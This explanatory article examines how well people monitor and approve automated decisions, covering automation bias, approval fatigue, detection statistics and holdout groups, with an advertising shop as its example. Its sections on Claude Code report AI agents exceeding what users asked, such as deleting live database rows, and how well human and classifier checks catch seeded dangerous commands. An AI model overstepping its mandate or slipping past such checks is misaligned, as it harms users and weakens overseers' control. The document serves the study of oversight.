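Researchers still know little about how people watch systems much more reliable than Skitka's aid. If an aid failed once in 1,000 events, each student would have to watch 6,000 events to encounter six failures, which would take about 67 hours at the experiment's pace. Researchers can shorten the test by using fewer failures per person, but then they need many more people. They can also make failures more common, but then the aid is less reliable than the systems they want to study.

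In 2026, Gaube and colleagues wrote that the conditions for effective human oversight of AI were yet to be understood. They warned that overseers can miss wrong outputs, fail to intervene effectively or introduce their own biases. Cars that steer themselves while the driver supervises are probably the most widespread example of people monitoring dependable automation. Vasta and Biondi (2025) undertook a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies disagreed about drivers' mental workload and about whether drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on. These measures show whether drivers are attending to the road, but a driver can look straight ahead and still miss a failure.

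### From a simulator to an advertising account

In Skitka's experiments, a gauge that nobody dealt with went back to normal after 10 seconds, so a problem counted as missed if the participant, who was also busy with a joystick, didn't catch it in that time. An error in the shop's tracking code stays there until someone repairs it, so the analyst gets another chance to notice it every day. If she had an independent 59% chance of noticing it each day, she would find it within three days about 93% of the time.

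Both assumptions may be wrong. Someone who accepted 24 orders as normal on Monday is more likely to accept 24 on Tuesday, and by the following week will see that number as usual for the campaign. The daily chance of catching the fault could also be far lower than 59%. At 5% a day, the fault would last 20 days on average, and the shop would lose 160 orders.

The students also had a big advantage, because a gauge in the red zone is unmistakable and they knew the gauges were always accurate. The platform's dashboard gives no such warning when an order is counted twice, and shows a campaign doing well. Normal variation in the data makes slow faults even harder to notice. The experiment couldn't test Bainbridge's point about the difficulty of judging a machine that decides better than its operator, because the correct answer was on the screen. The shop's analyst faces that difficulty whenever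 the platform makes a decision she wouldn't have made.

The decline in attention within a session probably matters less to the shop, because hardly anyone watches an advertising account for two hours. The analyst may look for ten minutes in the morning, which is too short for most of the decline that Mackworth found. Complacency is the bigger worry, since it depends on having other work and a system that performs consistently, and she has both. It could lead her to skip checks rather than look away during them. No simulator session would record that, because the participants can't leave.

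No published study appears to have measured how many errors people notice when they monitor an advertising, pricing or similar optimisation platform. There is no good way to convert the 59% from students in a simulator into an estimate for the shop, because some differences between the two settings favour the analyst and others favour the students. Unless the shop has measured its own detection rate, it should assume that a fault without an obvious alarm could last for weeks, and work out what that would cost.

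## What people catch when they review or approve each decision

When a person has to approve an action, the platform pauses until she answers, so she can't overlook the action as someone who is only monitoring could. Her typical mistake is to accept an error in what she is reviewing.

The students in Skitka's flight simulator noticed 59% of the events that the automated aid failed to announce but resisted only about 35% of its wrong instructions, even though being prompted may seem to make errors easier to catch.

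### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, one of the agent's permission prompts showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command was a seeded error, meaning a known error that someone puts into a stream of decisions on purpose and blocks from taking effect, even if the reviewer approves it.

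The testers stopped the command in 143 cases (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 89%, and its rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
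|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little to the check. The check alone would have stopped 89.0% of the commands, and adding the testers would have raised that to 89.6%, or 943 commands. Of the 116 commands that the check let through, the testers stopped about 5%, even lower than their overall rate.

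Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results while announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had a reason to prefer this outcome. It also gave no false-block rate for the study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a previous version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. So the check probably didn't reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately, but it may do worse on subtler errors than on clearly dangerous commands.

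The testers' score is also hard to apply to ordinary work. They had no projects of their own to lose, and they could reasonably assume that nobody would let them destroy anything important in a test environment. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be careful, and many real errors look more plausible than these commands did. The lack of anything to lose probably matters more, in which case 13.6% understates how well people would do on their own projects. To match the check, though, they would have to score far higher than 13.6%.

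Some of the fall from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between testers rather than how long they had been approving prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and the testers who got through more than 50 prompts before it may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and because an AI model graded the sessions. After both studies, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

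### Approval fatigue

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of requests were harmless. The seeded command is much better evidence, because every tester should have refused it.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests, nearly all harmless. Some people respond by turning the requests off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of 290 reports about agents that handle files, and that some users had accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

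In 31 of the reports, the user did get a prompt, but it showed only the command, not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for instance, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Even a well-rested reviewer would struggle to judge the effects from that prompt.

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of errands and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

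Their answers varied a lot depending on the action. 21% allowed the assistant to post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% allowed it to phone the airport to confirm a flight. Allowing the call isn't clearly a mistake, since it is harmless and might be useful. Excluding the call, the group blocked the other six actions 68% of the time.

Yan's participants had some advantages over Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 requests, each describing an action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. Bad requests were also common. In the earlier example with suspicion scores, a reviewer who treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad would catch 78% of errors if seven in 18 changes were wrong, but only 17% if one in 50 was. Rarity alone could produce a gap about as large as the one between the two experiments. This matters for the shop, which hopes nearly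 all of its platform's requests will be sound.

### Accepting a wrong answer with the evidence at hand

Approvers may also be influenced by who they think produced the answer. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, and a checklist that labelled each of the five answers correct or incorrect. The 5 was too harsh in half of the cases, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the rest, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. Each teacher was randomly assigned to read that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far these were from the fair ones.

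| Original mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 where 8 was fair (harsh) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 where 2 was fair (lenient) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

For harsh marks, the remaining unfairness was 22% larger under the AI label after adjusting for differences between the teachers, and about 14% larger without that adjustment. For lenient marks, Goulas and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A separate test on all the teachers together supported the finding that the direction of the error mattered.

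The label explains only part of the problem. The original marks were three points off, and teachers left about half of that error in place when the mark was too harsh and about 60% when it was too lenient, whether they thought a colleague or a machine had done the marking. They did this even though the checklist gave them what they needed to work out the right mark. The experiment had no group that marked the exercise from scratch, so it can't show how much of the remaining error came from seeing the original mark of 5. Some teachers may have had their own reasons for avoiding very high or very low marks, and no pupil's grade was at stake.

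If the same pattern held in advertising, the shop's marketing assistant would be more willing to accept an unjustified cut to a campaign's budget from the platform than from a colleague, but she might not be more willing to accept an unjustified increase. Nobody appears to have tested this, and there is no checklist of correct answers for judging a budget proposal.

People accepted wrong advice from machines long before current AI. During a simulated engine fire in a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist followed its advice even though the cockpit instruments contradicted it. Of those with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error.

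Researchers call this form of automation bias an error of commission. Skitka's students made errors of omission when they missed unannounced events. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, among other works, for the view that automation bias comes mainly from trusting a system too much.

Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish a weak form, in which people don't look at the contradicting evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. In the double-counting example, the assistant shows the weak form if she releases the platform's budget move without opening the order book. She shows the strong form if she opens it, finds 12 orders where the platform reports 24, and still releases the move because she trusts the platform more. A reminder to check the order book would help only with the weak form.

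Complacency seemed to disappear when monitoring was a person's only task, but removing other tasks is less effective against automation bias. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, found that people accept wrong automated advice even when they have no other task, for example when reading heart traces or looking for cancer on scans. Even if the shop gave its assistant no other work, she might still accept bad budget moves.

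### Whether the reviewer improves on the machine

A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting good decisions, which the detection rates don't measure. To learn whether the reviewer improves results overall, a researcher has to compare how well the reviewer and the machine do as a team with how well each does alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that made this comparison, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. This is close to approval, although participants could usually choose a different answer instead of just refusing.

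Vaccaro and her co-authors measured differences in standard deviations to compare experiments with different scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse by 0.23 than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever performed better over the whole task rather than case by case. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.23 moves an average result from the 50th percentile to about the 41st.

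The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One study in the analysis used the same experimental design for several tasks. Its AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the two together. On photographs of birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

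Newer AI doesn't seem to have changed this pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, so individual results may be wrong. The general finding is more believable because it agrees with the earlier analysis, which used conventional methods.

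Neither analysis shows whether the shop should have an approver, because both measure average performance and her job may be to stop a few expensive mistakes. Suppose the platform proposes 100 budget moves, one of which would lose $1,000. The approver stops that one but also refuses five good moves that would each have earned $20. Only 95 of the decisions are then correct, compared with 99 without her, but the shop is $900 better off.

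But that depends on her stopping the expensive move, and the detection rates give little reason to expect that she would. If she caught only 13.6% of such moves, she would save the shop $136 on average but cost it $100 in refusals, plus the cost of her time.

### Why some reviewers catch more

Knowledge that doesn't come from the machine seems to help reviewers most. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, so they did more than twice as well as inexperienced ones on the misleading cases but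 still got most of them wrong.

Other medical studies found similar results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts and people with more confidence in their own judgment were less likely to follow incorrect advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on X-rays reduced students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 across all participants.

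Neither confidence with technology nor explanations from the AI are a substitute for independent knowledge. In the teacher experiment, the extra deference to harsh AI marks appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or rated their technological skills highly, though the differences between groups were uncertain. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations didn't significantly protect them.

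Reviewers sometimes need different information more than greater skill. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists performed better when given contextual information that the AI didn't have. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, which shows that reviewers can err by trusting an AI too little as well as too much. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew, which would make agreement between the two look like stronger evidence than it was.

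Likewise, a trainee who opens the order book is better placed to catch the shop's double-counted campaign than an analyst with 20 years' experience who looks only at the dashboard.

Looking something up takes time, and the evidence on time is thinner because most of it is self-reported. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about their coding agents. People described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were in a hurry. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 approvals, or about eight seconds each. That may be enough time to decide whether an AI assistant should buy a lounge pass, but not to compare a campaign with the order book. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that operator errors caused by an unreasonable workload may not count as automation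 bias. By that argument, the shop couldn't blame its human assistant for approving bad changes if it gave her no time to check them.

A large number of requests makes the shortage of time worse. Suppose the shop asked the assistant to approve all 240 daily bid changes in one sitting, and she caught 17% of errors in the first 50 and 5% after that, roughly the rates for Anthropic's testers. If one bid a day were wrong, at a random point in the list, she would catch about one in 13 of these errors. The rates may not carry over from coding to advertising, but the shop should want a higher catch rate if it is paying for four hours of approval a day.

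People also look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for the user to approve before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. The difference suggests that the same people who approve small requests with little thought will stop and think about a whole plan, although they may reject a plan because they want something else rather than because they found an error.

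Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found a similar split in a survey of 203 developers. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, so knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people review actions closely.

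A larger decision is probably easier to judge because the reviewer can compare it with what she wants. The shop's manager knows whether she wants to spend half of next month's budget on winter coats, but she has no such opinion about raising one campaign's bid by three cents. Approving the month's plan would make better use of what she knows, though it would not show whether the 7,200 bid changes that followed kept to the plan.

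## What performance data can show an overseer, and how late

Suppose the manager approves next month's plan and asks the analyst to check each morning whether it is working. Even if the analyst always pays attention, she can miss a fault because the data don't show it yet or never will.

A campaign with 1,000 clicks a day and a conversion rate (the share of clicks that become orders) of exactly 2% averages 20 orders a day. By chance alone, the count ranges from 12 to 28 on about 95% of days. If the rate drops to 1.6%, the average falls to 16 orders a day, but the count will still be within that range on most days.

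### How long a fall takes to show

To tell a real fall from bad luck, the analyst has to compare enough clicks from before and after it. The number she needs depends on two error rates. At 5% significance, she raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. At 80% power, she detects a fall of the size she is looking for 80% of the time. If p₁ is the conversion rate before the fall and p₂ is the rate after it, each period needs n clicks:

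n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the two error rates. For a fall from 2% to 1.6%, n is about 17,300. One campaign gets 1,000 clicks a day, so the analyst needs about 17 days of data after the fall, during which the platform resets that campaign's bid about 415 times. If the same fall affects all ten campaigns, she can pool their clicks and detect it in under two days.

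She would notice a complete tracking failure much sooner. If the true rate is still 2%, the chance of n clicks in a row without an order is 0.98ⁿ. For 345 clicks, which take one campaign about eight hours, that is roughly 1 in 1,000. The last row of this table uses this calculation, and the other rows use the formula above.

| Recorded rate falls from 2% to | Clicks needed afterwards | Time, one campaign | Time, if all ten are affected | Bid resets in one campaign by then | Orders one campaign has lost by then |
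|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 73,100 | 73 days | 7 days | 1,755 | 146 |
| 1.6% | 17,300 | 17 days | Under 2 days | 415 | 69 |
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 2.3 days | 6 hours | 56 | 23 |
| 0% (tracking broken) | 345 | 8 hours | 50 minutes | 8 | 7 (unrecorded, not lost) |

A small fault can cost the shop more than a large one before anyone can detect it. Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the clicks needed to detect it, so the shop loses about twice as many orders in the meantime. At $50 each, replacing the 69 orders in the second row would cost about $3,500.

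Pooling helps only when the campaigns share the fault. If one campaign's rate falls to 1.6% and the other nine stay at 2%, the overall rate drops to 1.96%. Someone who watched only the overall rate would need 1.9 million clicks to detect the drop, which would take about 190 days.

These waits assume that nothing else has changed. A long record of a stable 2% rate would cut the 17 days to about nine, because only the new rate would be uncertain. But few shops have a record like that covering sales, holidays and new competitors. The platform also keeps changing the bid during the wait, which can change who clicks. Even when the analyst is sure that the rate has fallen, she may not know which of the 415 resets caused the drop, if any did.

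The formula also assumes that each day's data is independent. In online experiments, the same people often appear on consecutive days, so an extra day adds less information than a day of new people would, as Perini, Garrard and colleagues explain in *Let Them Peek* (2026). Their correction, for tests at Meta, replaces t days with t² divided by the sum of the correlations between all ordered pairs of days, including each day's correlation of 1 with itself. If every pair of different days had a correlation of 0.1, 17 days would hold as much information as 6.5 independent days.

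### Checking every day

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single comparison at a time chosen in advance. If an analyst instead compares the figures every morning for 17 days and reacts the first time the difference is significant, she has roughly a 20% chance of a false alarm for one campaign when nothing has changed. Across ten independent campaigns, the chance of at least one false alarm is close to 90%.

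*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) examines continuous checking of A/B tests, which randomly show people one of two versions of something. It reports that this checking can more than double the false-alarm rate with 10,000 observations. Anyone who keeps checking forever is certain to see a significant difference eventually, even between two identical versions.

The eight-hour rule for broken tracking has the same weakness. The 1-in-1,000 chance applies to the clicks after each order, and each campaign has 7,300 orders a year. Even if the tracking worked perfectly, a continuous check would therefore find about seven runs of 345 clicks without an order per campaign each year, or nearly 70 across the shop. Waiting for 690 clicks, about 17 hours, would reduce this to about one false alarm across the shop in 15 years.

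The analyst can check repeatedly if she uses a stricter test. For example, checking once a week for four weeks and requiring 1.25% significance each time keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. She would then need about 25 days instead of 17 to have the same 80% chance of detecting the fall to 1.6%.

Johari and colleagues' method adjusts the test so that the false-alarm rate stays below the chosen level no matter when someone stops the test. A simulation in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) used survey data with no real effect and tested for one after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests severely inflated the false-alarm rate, while a test like Johari and colleagues' kept it below 5%.

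Perini and colleagues instead plan a limited number of checks and set a threshold for each. On about 2,000 of Meta's online tests, their rule would have shortened the average test from 14 days to about eight. But they designed it for a 10% false-alarm rate, twice the rate in the shop's calculation. The error rates also hold only if people stop when the rule requires it, and Perini and colleagues report that people often wait for more data.

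### Errors that more clicks won't reveal

Better statistics can help reveal an error only if the data contain evidence of it. A platform usually credits an order to an ad if the customer clicked the ad first, but some of those customers would have bought anyway. Collecting more clicks makes the count of credited orders more precise, but doesn't show how many of those orders the ads caused.

In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2014, published in *Econometrica* in 2015), Blake, Nosko and Tadelis measured the difference at eBay by turning ads off. In March 2012, eBay stopped advertising on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine for searches that included its own name. Seasonally adjusted, total clicks from Microsoft's search engine to eBay fell by only about 0.5%, because people clicked the free link to eBay instead.

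People who search for "ebay shoes" already know about eBay, so the researchers ran a larger test on other searches, such as "used gibson les paul". They stopped these ads for 60 days in 68 of the 210 market areas in the United States. Credited sales (purchases within 24 hours of a click on a Google ad) fell by more than 72% in those areas. But the ads had added only an estimated 0.66% to total sales, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

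Blake and colleagues then compared estimates of the return on investment (ROI) from different methods. Relating sales to advertising spending in the usual way gave more than 4,100%, and controlling for date and location still gave more than 1,400%. The experiment gave −63%, which means eBay lost about 63 cents of every dollar it spent on the ads. The 95% confidence interval ran from −124% to −3%, so even the upper end was a loss.

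The ads did win new customers and increased purchases by people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year. But most of the money went on clicks from frequent buyers, whose purchases the ads didn't affect. The researchers measured short-term returns for a very well-known company and calculated ROI from public estimates of eBay's revenue and spending. A small shop probably has far more potential customers who have never heard of it, so its own return may not be negative, but it should still assume that it would have received some of the orders credited to its ads anyway.

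Similar gaps appear in more recent data from other companies. *Close Enough?* (2022) compared experiments on 1,673 Facebook advertising campaigns with estimates from statistical models that used more than 5,000 details about users and campaigns. For the outcomes closest to a sale, the median increase in the experiments was 5%. One of the better-known modelling methods typically missed the experimental result by 57 percentage points, although it had more data than an individual advertiser could get.

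*Attributed, But Not Incremental*, by Li, Yuan and colleagues at TikTok (2026), compares the number of new users credited to the company's own advertising with the number that experiments supported. In eight examples from two markets, the credited number was 2.8 to 4.3 times the experimental one. TikTok selected the examples and kept most of the underlying figures confidential, so the size of the gap may not be typical even for TikTok.

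**Returns and cancellations** can also hide a bad decision, because they arrive after the platform has counted the order. Suppose a new ad exaggerates what a product does, and customers send back 20% of orders instead of 10%. By the formula above, detecting this takes about 200 orders, or ten days of one campaign's sales. But if customers have 30 days to return the product, the shop may wait up to 40 days for complete data. During that time, the platform resets the bid about 950 times, counting the returned orders as successes.

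**A goal that leaves out something important** is worse, because the missing information never arrives. Suppose two campaigns each cost $1,000 a day. One brings in 20 orders a day that each earn the shop $80 before advertising costs, and the other brings in 25 that each earn $45. A platform that maximises orders will move the first campaign's money to the second. If the second campaign's results per dollar stay the same, the platform will report five more orders a day while the shop's daily profit falls by $475. The analyst can find the loss only in figures that include profit.

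### Why the platform's own dashboard is weak evidence

A dashboard usually shows the quantity the platform is trying to increase. If the platform increases credited orders without selling more, the dashboard will still show an improvement. An advertiser can make the same mistake in its own accounts. In 2013, Google advised advertisers to calculate their return from the revenue of sales made through its ads, minus the cost of the ads. Blake and colleagues objected that this revenue includes purchases by customers who would have bought anyway. They also noted that advertising companies, publishers and analytics consultants benefit when advertisers increase their budgets.

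The platform's choices also make lucky results look like good decisions. If all ten of the shop's campaigns convert at exactly 2% and each gets 1,000 clicks a day, the best one on a given day will still have about 27 orders on average. The next day, that campaign will average its usual 20. A platform that moves money to the winner each morning can therefore have a record of choosing campaigns that had just done well, even though its choices have no effect on sales. Perini and colleagues warn of a similar bias in tests that stop early on a good result, which is likely to exaggerate the true effect.

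The platform's actions affect its later data, so it can also make its own predictions come true. Suppose it predicts that people over 60 rarely buy, and moves their ads to cheap placements that hardly anyone notices. Few people over 60 will then buy, and the prediction will look correct.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a more serious version of this problem in medicine in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. It uses a model to predict who will live longest and treats only them. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients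 who would benefit most. Without it they die even sooner, and the model appears to separate long and short survivors better than before.

The paper proves that this can happen in a simplified setting with two groups of patients, where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. It doesn't show how often this happens in real hospitals, but the result means an overseer can't treat accurate predictions as proof that a system is helping. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model's predicted risks match outcomes both before and after it starts guiding treatment, using the model has changed nothing.

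### A group that the platform doesn't touch

The shop can get better evidence by leaving a random group of people out of the platform's decisions and comparing their orders with everyone else's over the same period. A holiday or a competitor's sale should affect both groups about equally, so if their orders differ by more than chance would explain, the platform is probably the cause.

The shop could test whether the platform's changes help by continuing to show ads to such a group but freezing the ads' bids, budgets and text. To test whether the ads cause sales, it would have to show the group no ads and compare total orders, including those from people who never clicked. According to *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026), this kind of comparison works wherever the sales take place, because it counts everything each group buys.

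The shop must choose a group size that balances fast detection against lost orders. Suppose the platform's conversion rate has fallen to 1.6% in all ten campaigns, while frozen settings would still produce 2%. The table shows how long the shop would need to detect the difference, using the same error rates as before. The last column shows what the shop would give up in normal times if the platform's changes bring in four more orders per 1,000 clicks than frozen settings would.

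| Share of clicks with frozen settings | Clicks a day in that group | Time to detect the fault | Orders given up in normal times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 97 days | 0.4 a day |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 days | 4 a day |
| 50% | 5,000 | 3.5 days | 20 a day |

For the shop, 10% looks reasonable. Replacing the four orders a day it would give up would cost about $200, or 2% of the advertising budget, and the shop would know within two weeks if the platform had become much worse than leaving the settings alone. With 1%, finding out would take more than three months.

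*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) works out this compromise for medical risk scores. One of its examples is a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. If the score works, high-risk women get aspirin and fewer of them become ill, so a new score based on their records would underestimate the danger. To avoid this, doctors could treat a random group without the score and use only that group's records for the update.

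The women in that group would lose the benefit of the score, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that having no such group is often worse, because an inaccurate update would affect everyone. They also show that, under their assumptions, the total harm from using a comparison group grows no faster than the population to the power of two-thirds. At that rate, eight times as many people would mean about four times the total harm, or half as much per person. Comparison groups are therefore easier to justify on large platforms than in small shops.

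The shop has to create its group deliberately. It can't use campaigns the platform happened to leave alone, since the platform may have done so because they were doing well. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues make the same point about patients who received a risk score but no treatment.

Random selection also doesn't fix measurement errors. If the tracking code counts every order twice, it will do so in both groups, and the comparison will look normal. If the shop cares about profit but compares orders, it will repeat the platform's mistake of measuring the wrong thing. People can also be counted in the wrong group. eBay assigned sales by customers' shipping addresses, so someone who saw an ad while travelling could count as a person who hadn't. A comparison group can show that the platform is doing harm without showing which of its thousands of changes is responsible.

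Testing whether ads pay for themselves is much harder than testing whether frozen settings would do better. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 large experiments, covering $2.8 million of ad spending, with major American retailers and financial firms. The median confidence interval for ROI was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser with a true return of 10% might therefore be unable to rule out a loss of 40% or a gain of 60%.

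Their earlier draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), explains why with a typical retail campaign. The campaign cost 14 cents per person, and to earn a 25% return it had to raise average sales by 35 cents per person. But sales averaged $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75 because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. With N people in each group, the expected test statistic is √(N/2) times the ratio of the effect to the standard deviation. With a million people in each group, this is 3.3, which is usually enough to show that the ads had an effect. With 100,000 in each, it is about 1, and the test would miss the effect 74% of the time.

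Showing that ads have some effect is easier than showing that they're profitable. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none could do so for a 10% return. Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, where advertising may have a larger effect relative to normal sales. But small firms have fewer customers to include in a test. Even eBay had trouble when it repeated its brand-name test in Germany, where Google let it target only 16 regions. It found no measurable effect on revenue, but daily sales varied so much that a small effect would have been very hard to detect.

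Advertising companies reach similar conclusions about their own tools. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) treats randomised experiments as the best evidence of what ads cause, but finds them too noisy and coarse to assign credit to individual ads, so it combines them with statistical models. At TikTok, Li and colleagues use occasional experiments to correct the daily figures for results credited to ads. In the eight examples they give, the corrected figures came within 10% of the results of experiments they had not used to make the corrections.

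More simply, the shop could turn off its ads in a random selection of regions for a month, once or twice a year, and compare total orders in its own books. If the ads turned out to cause 120 of the 200 daily orders the platform credits to them, the true advertising cost per order would be about $83 instead of $50. The analyst could then multiply the dashboard's order total by 0.6 until the next test. The estimate would probably have a wide margin of error, and the right multiplier may differ between campaigns and change over time, especially if the platform learns to target the orders that are easiest to credit to ads.

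## Choosing which decisions wait for a person

If the shop turns off its ads in a few regions for a month, it may learn that it has been overpaying for orders, and it can then pay less. By contrast, thousands of people will have read a false claim about a product by the end of the month. The shop therefore has to decide in advance which changes need approval, which can go ahead while someone monitors them, and which need only limits. It can do this by applying the same six tests to each decision on its list.

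### Six tests for each decision

The first test is whether a decision changes the loop's goal, data or limits. If it does, it should wait for a person even if it looks small, because any mistake in it will carry over to every later decision. For example, if nobody notices for a month that the platform is bidding for newsletter sign-ups instead of orders, it will have made about 7,200 bid changes and spent $300,000 on the wrong goal.

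Research on AI agents also suggests checking early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. In a typical run, someone who checked only the last step would have been looking long after the original mistake. An AI model read and labelled the runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

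Decisions that affect a person's rights should also wait for someone with the time and authority to consider the individual case, and some laws require this. For example, a platform might suspend a worker for low output or stop showing job advertisements to older people. The company's costs are a poor guide to whether a person should review such decisions, because the person harmed doesn't share the savings. She may also have circumstances that a fixed rule ignores.

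The next question is whether the shop can undo the action and its effects. Restoring an old setting won't help for long if the cause of the mistake is still there. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. If the shop reversed a budget move caused by double-counted orders but didn't fix the tracking code, the platform would propose the same move the next morning. When an action is irreversible, approval is the last chance to prevent the harm. Such actions are usually rare (under 1% in Anthropic's sample of agent actions), so making them wait causes little delay overall.

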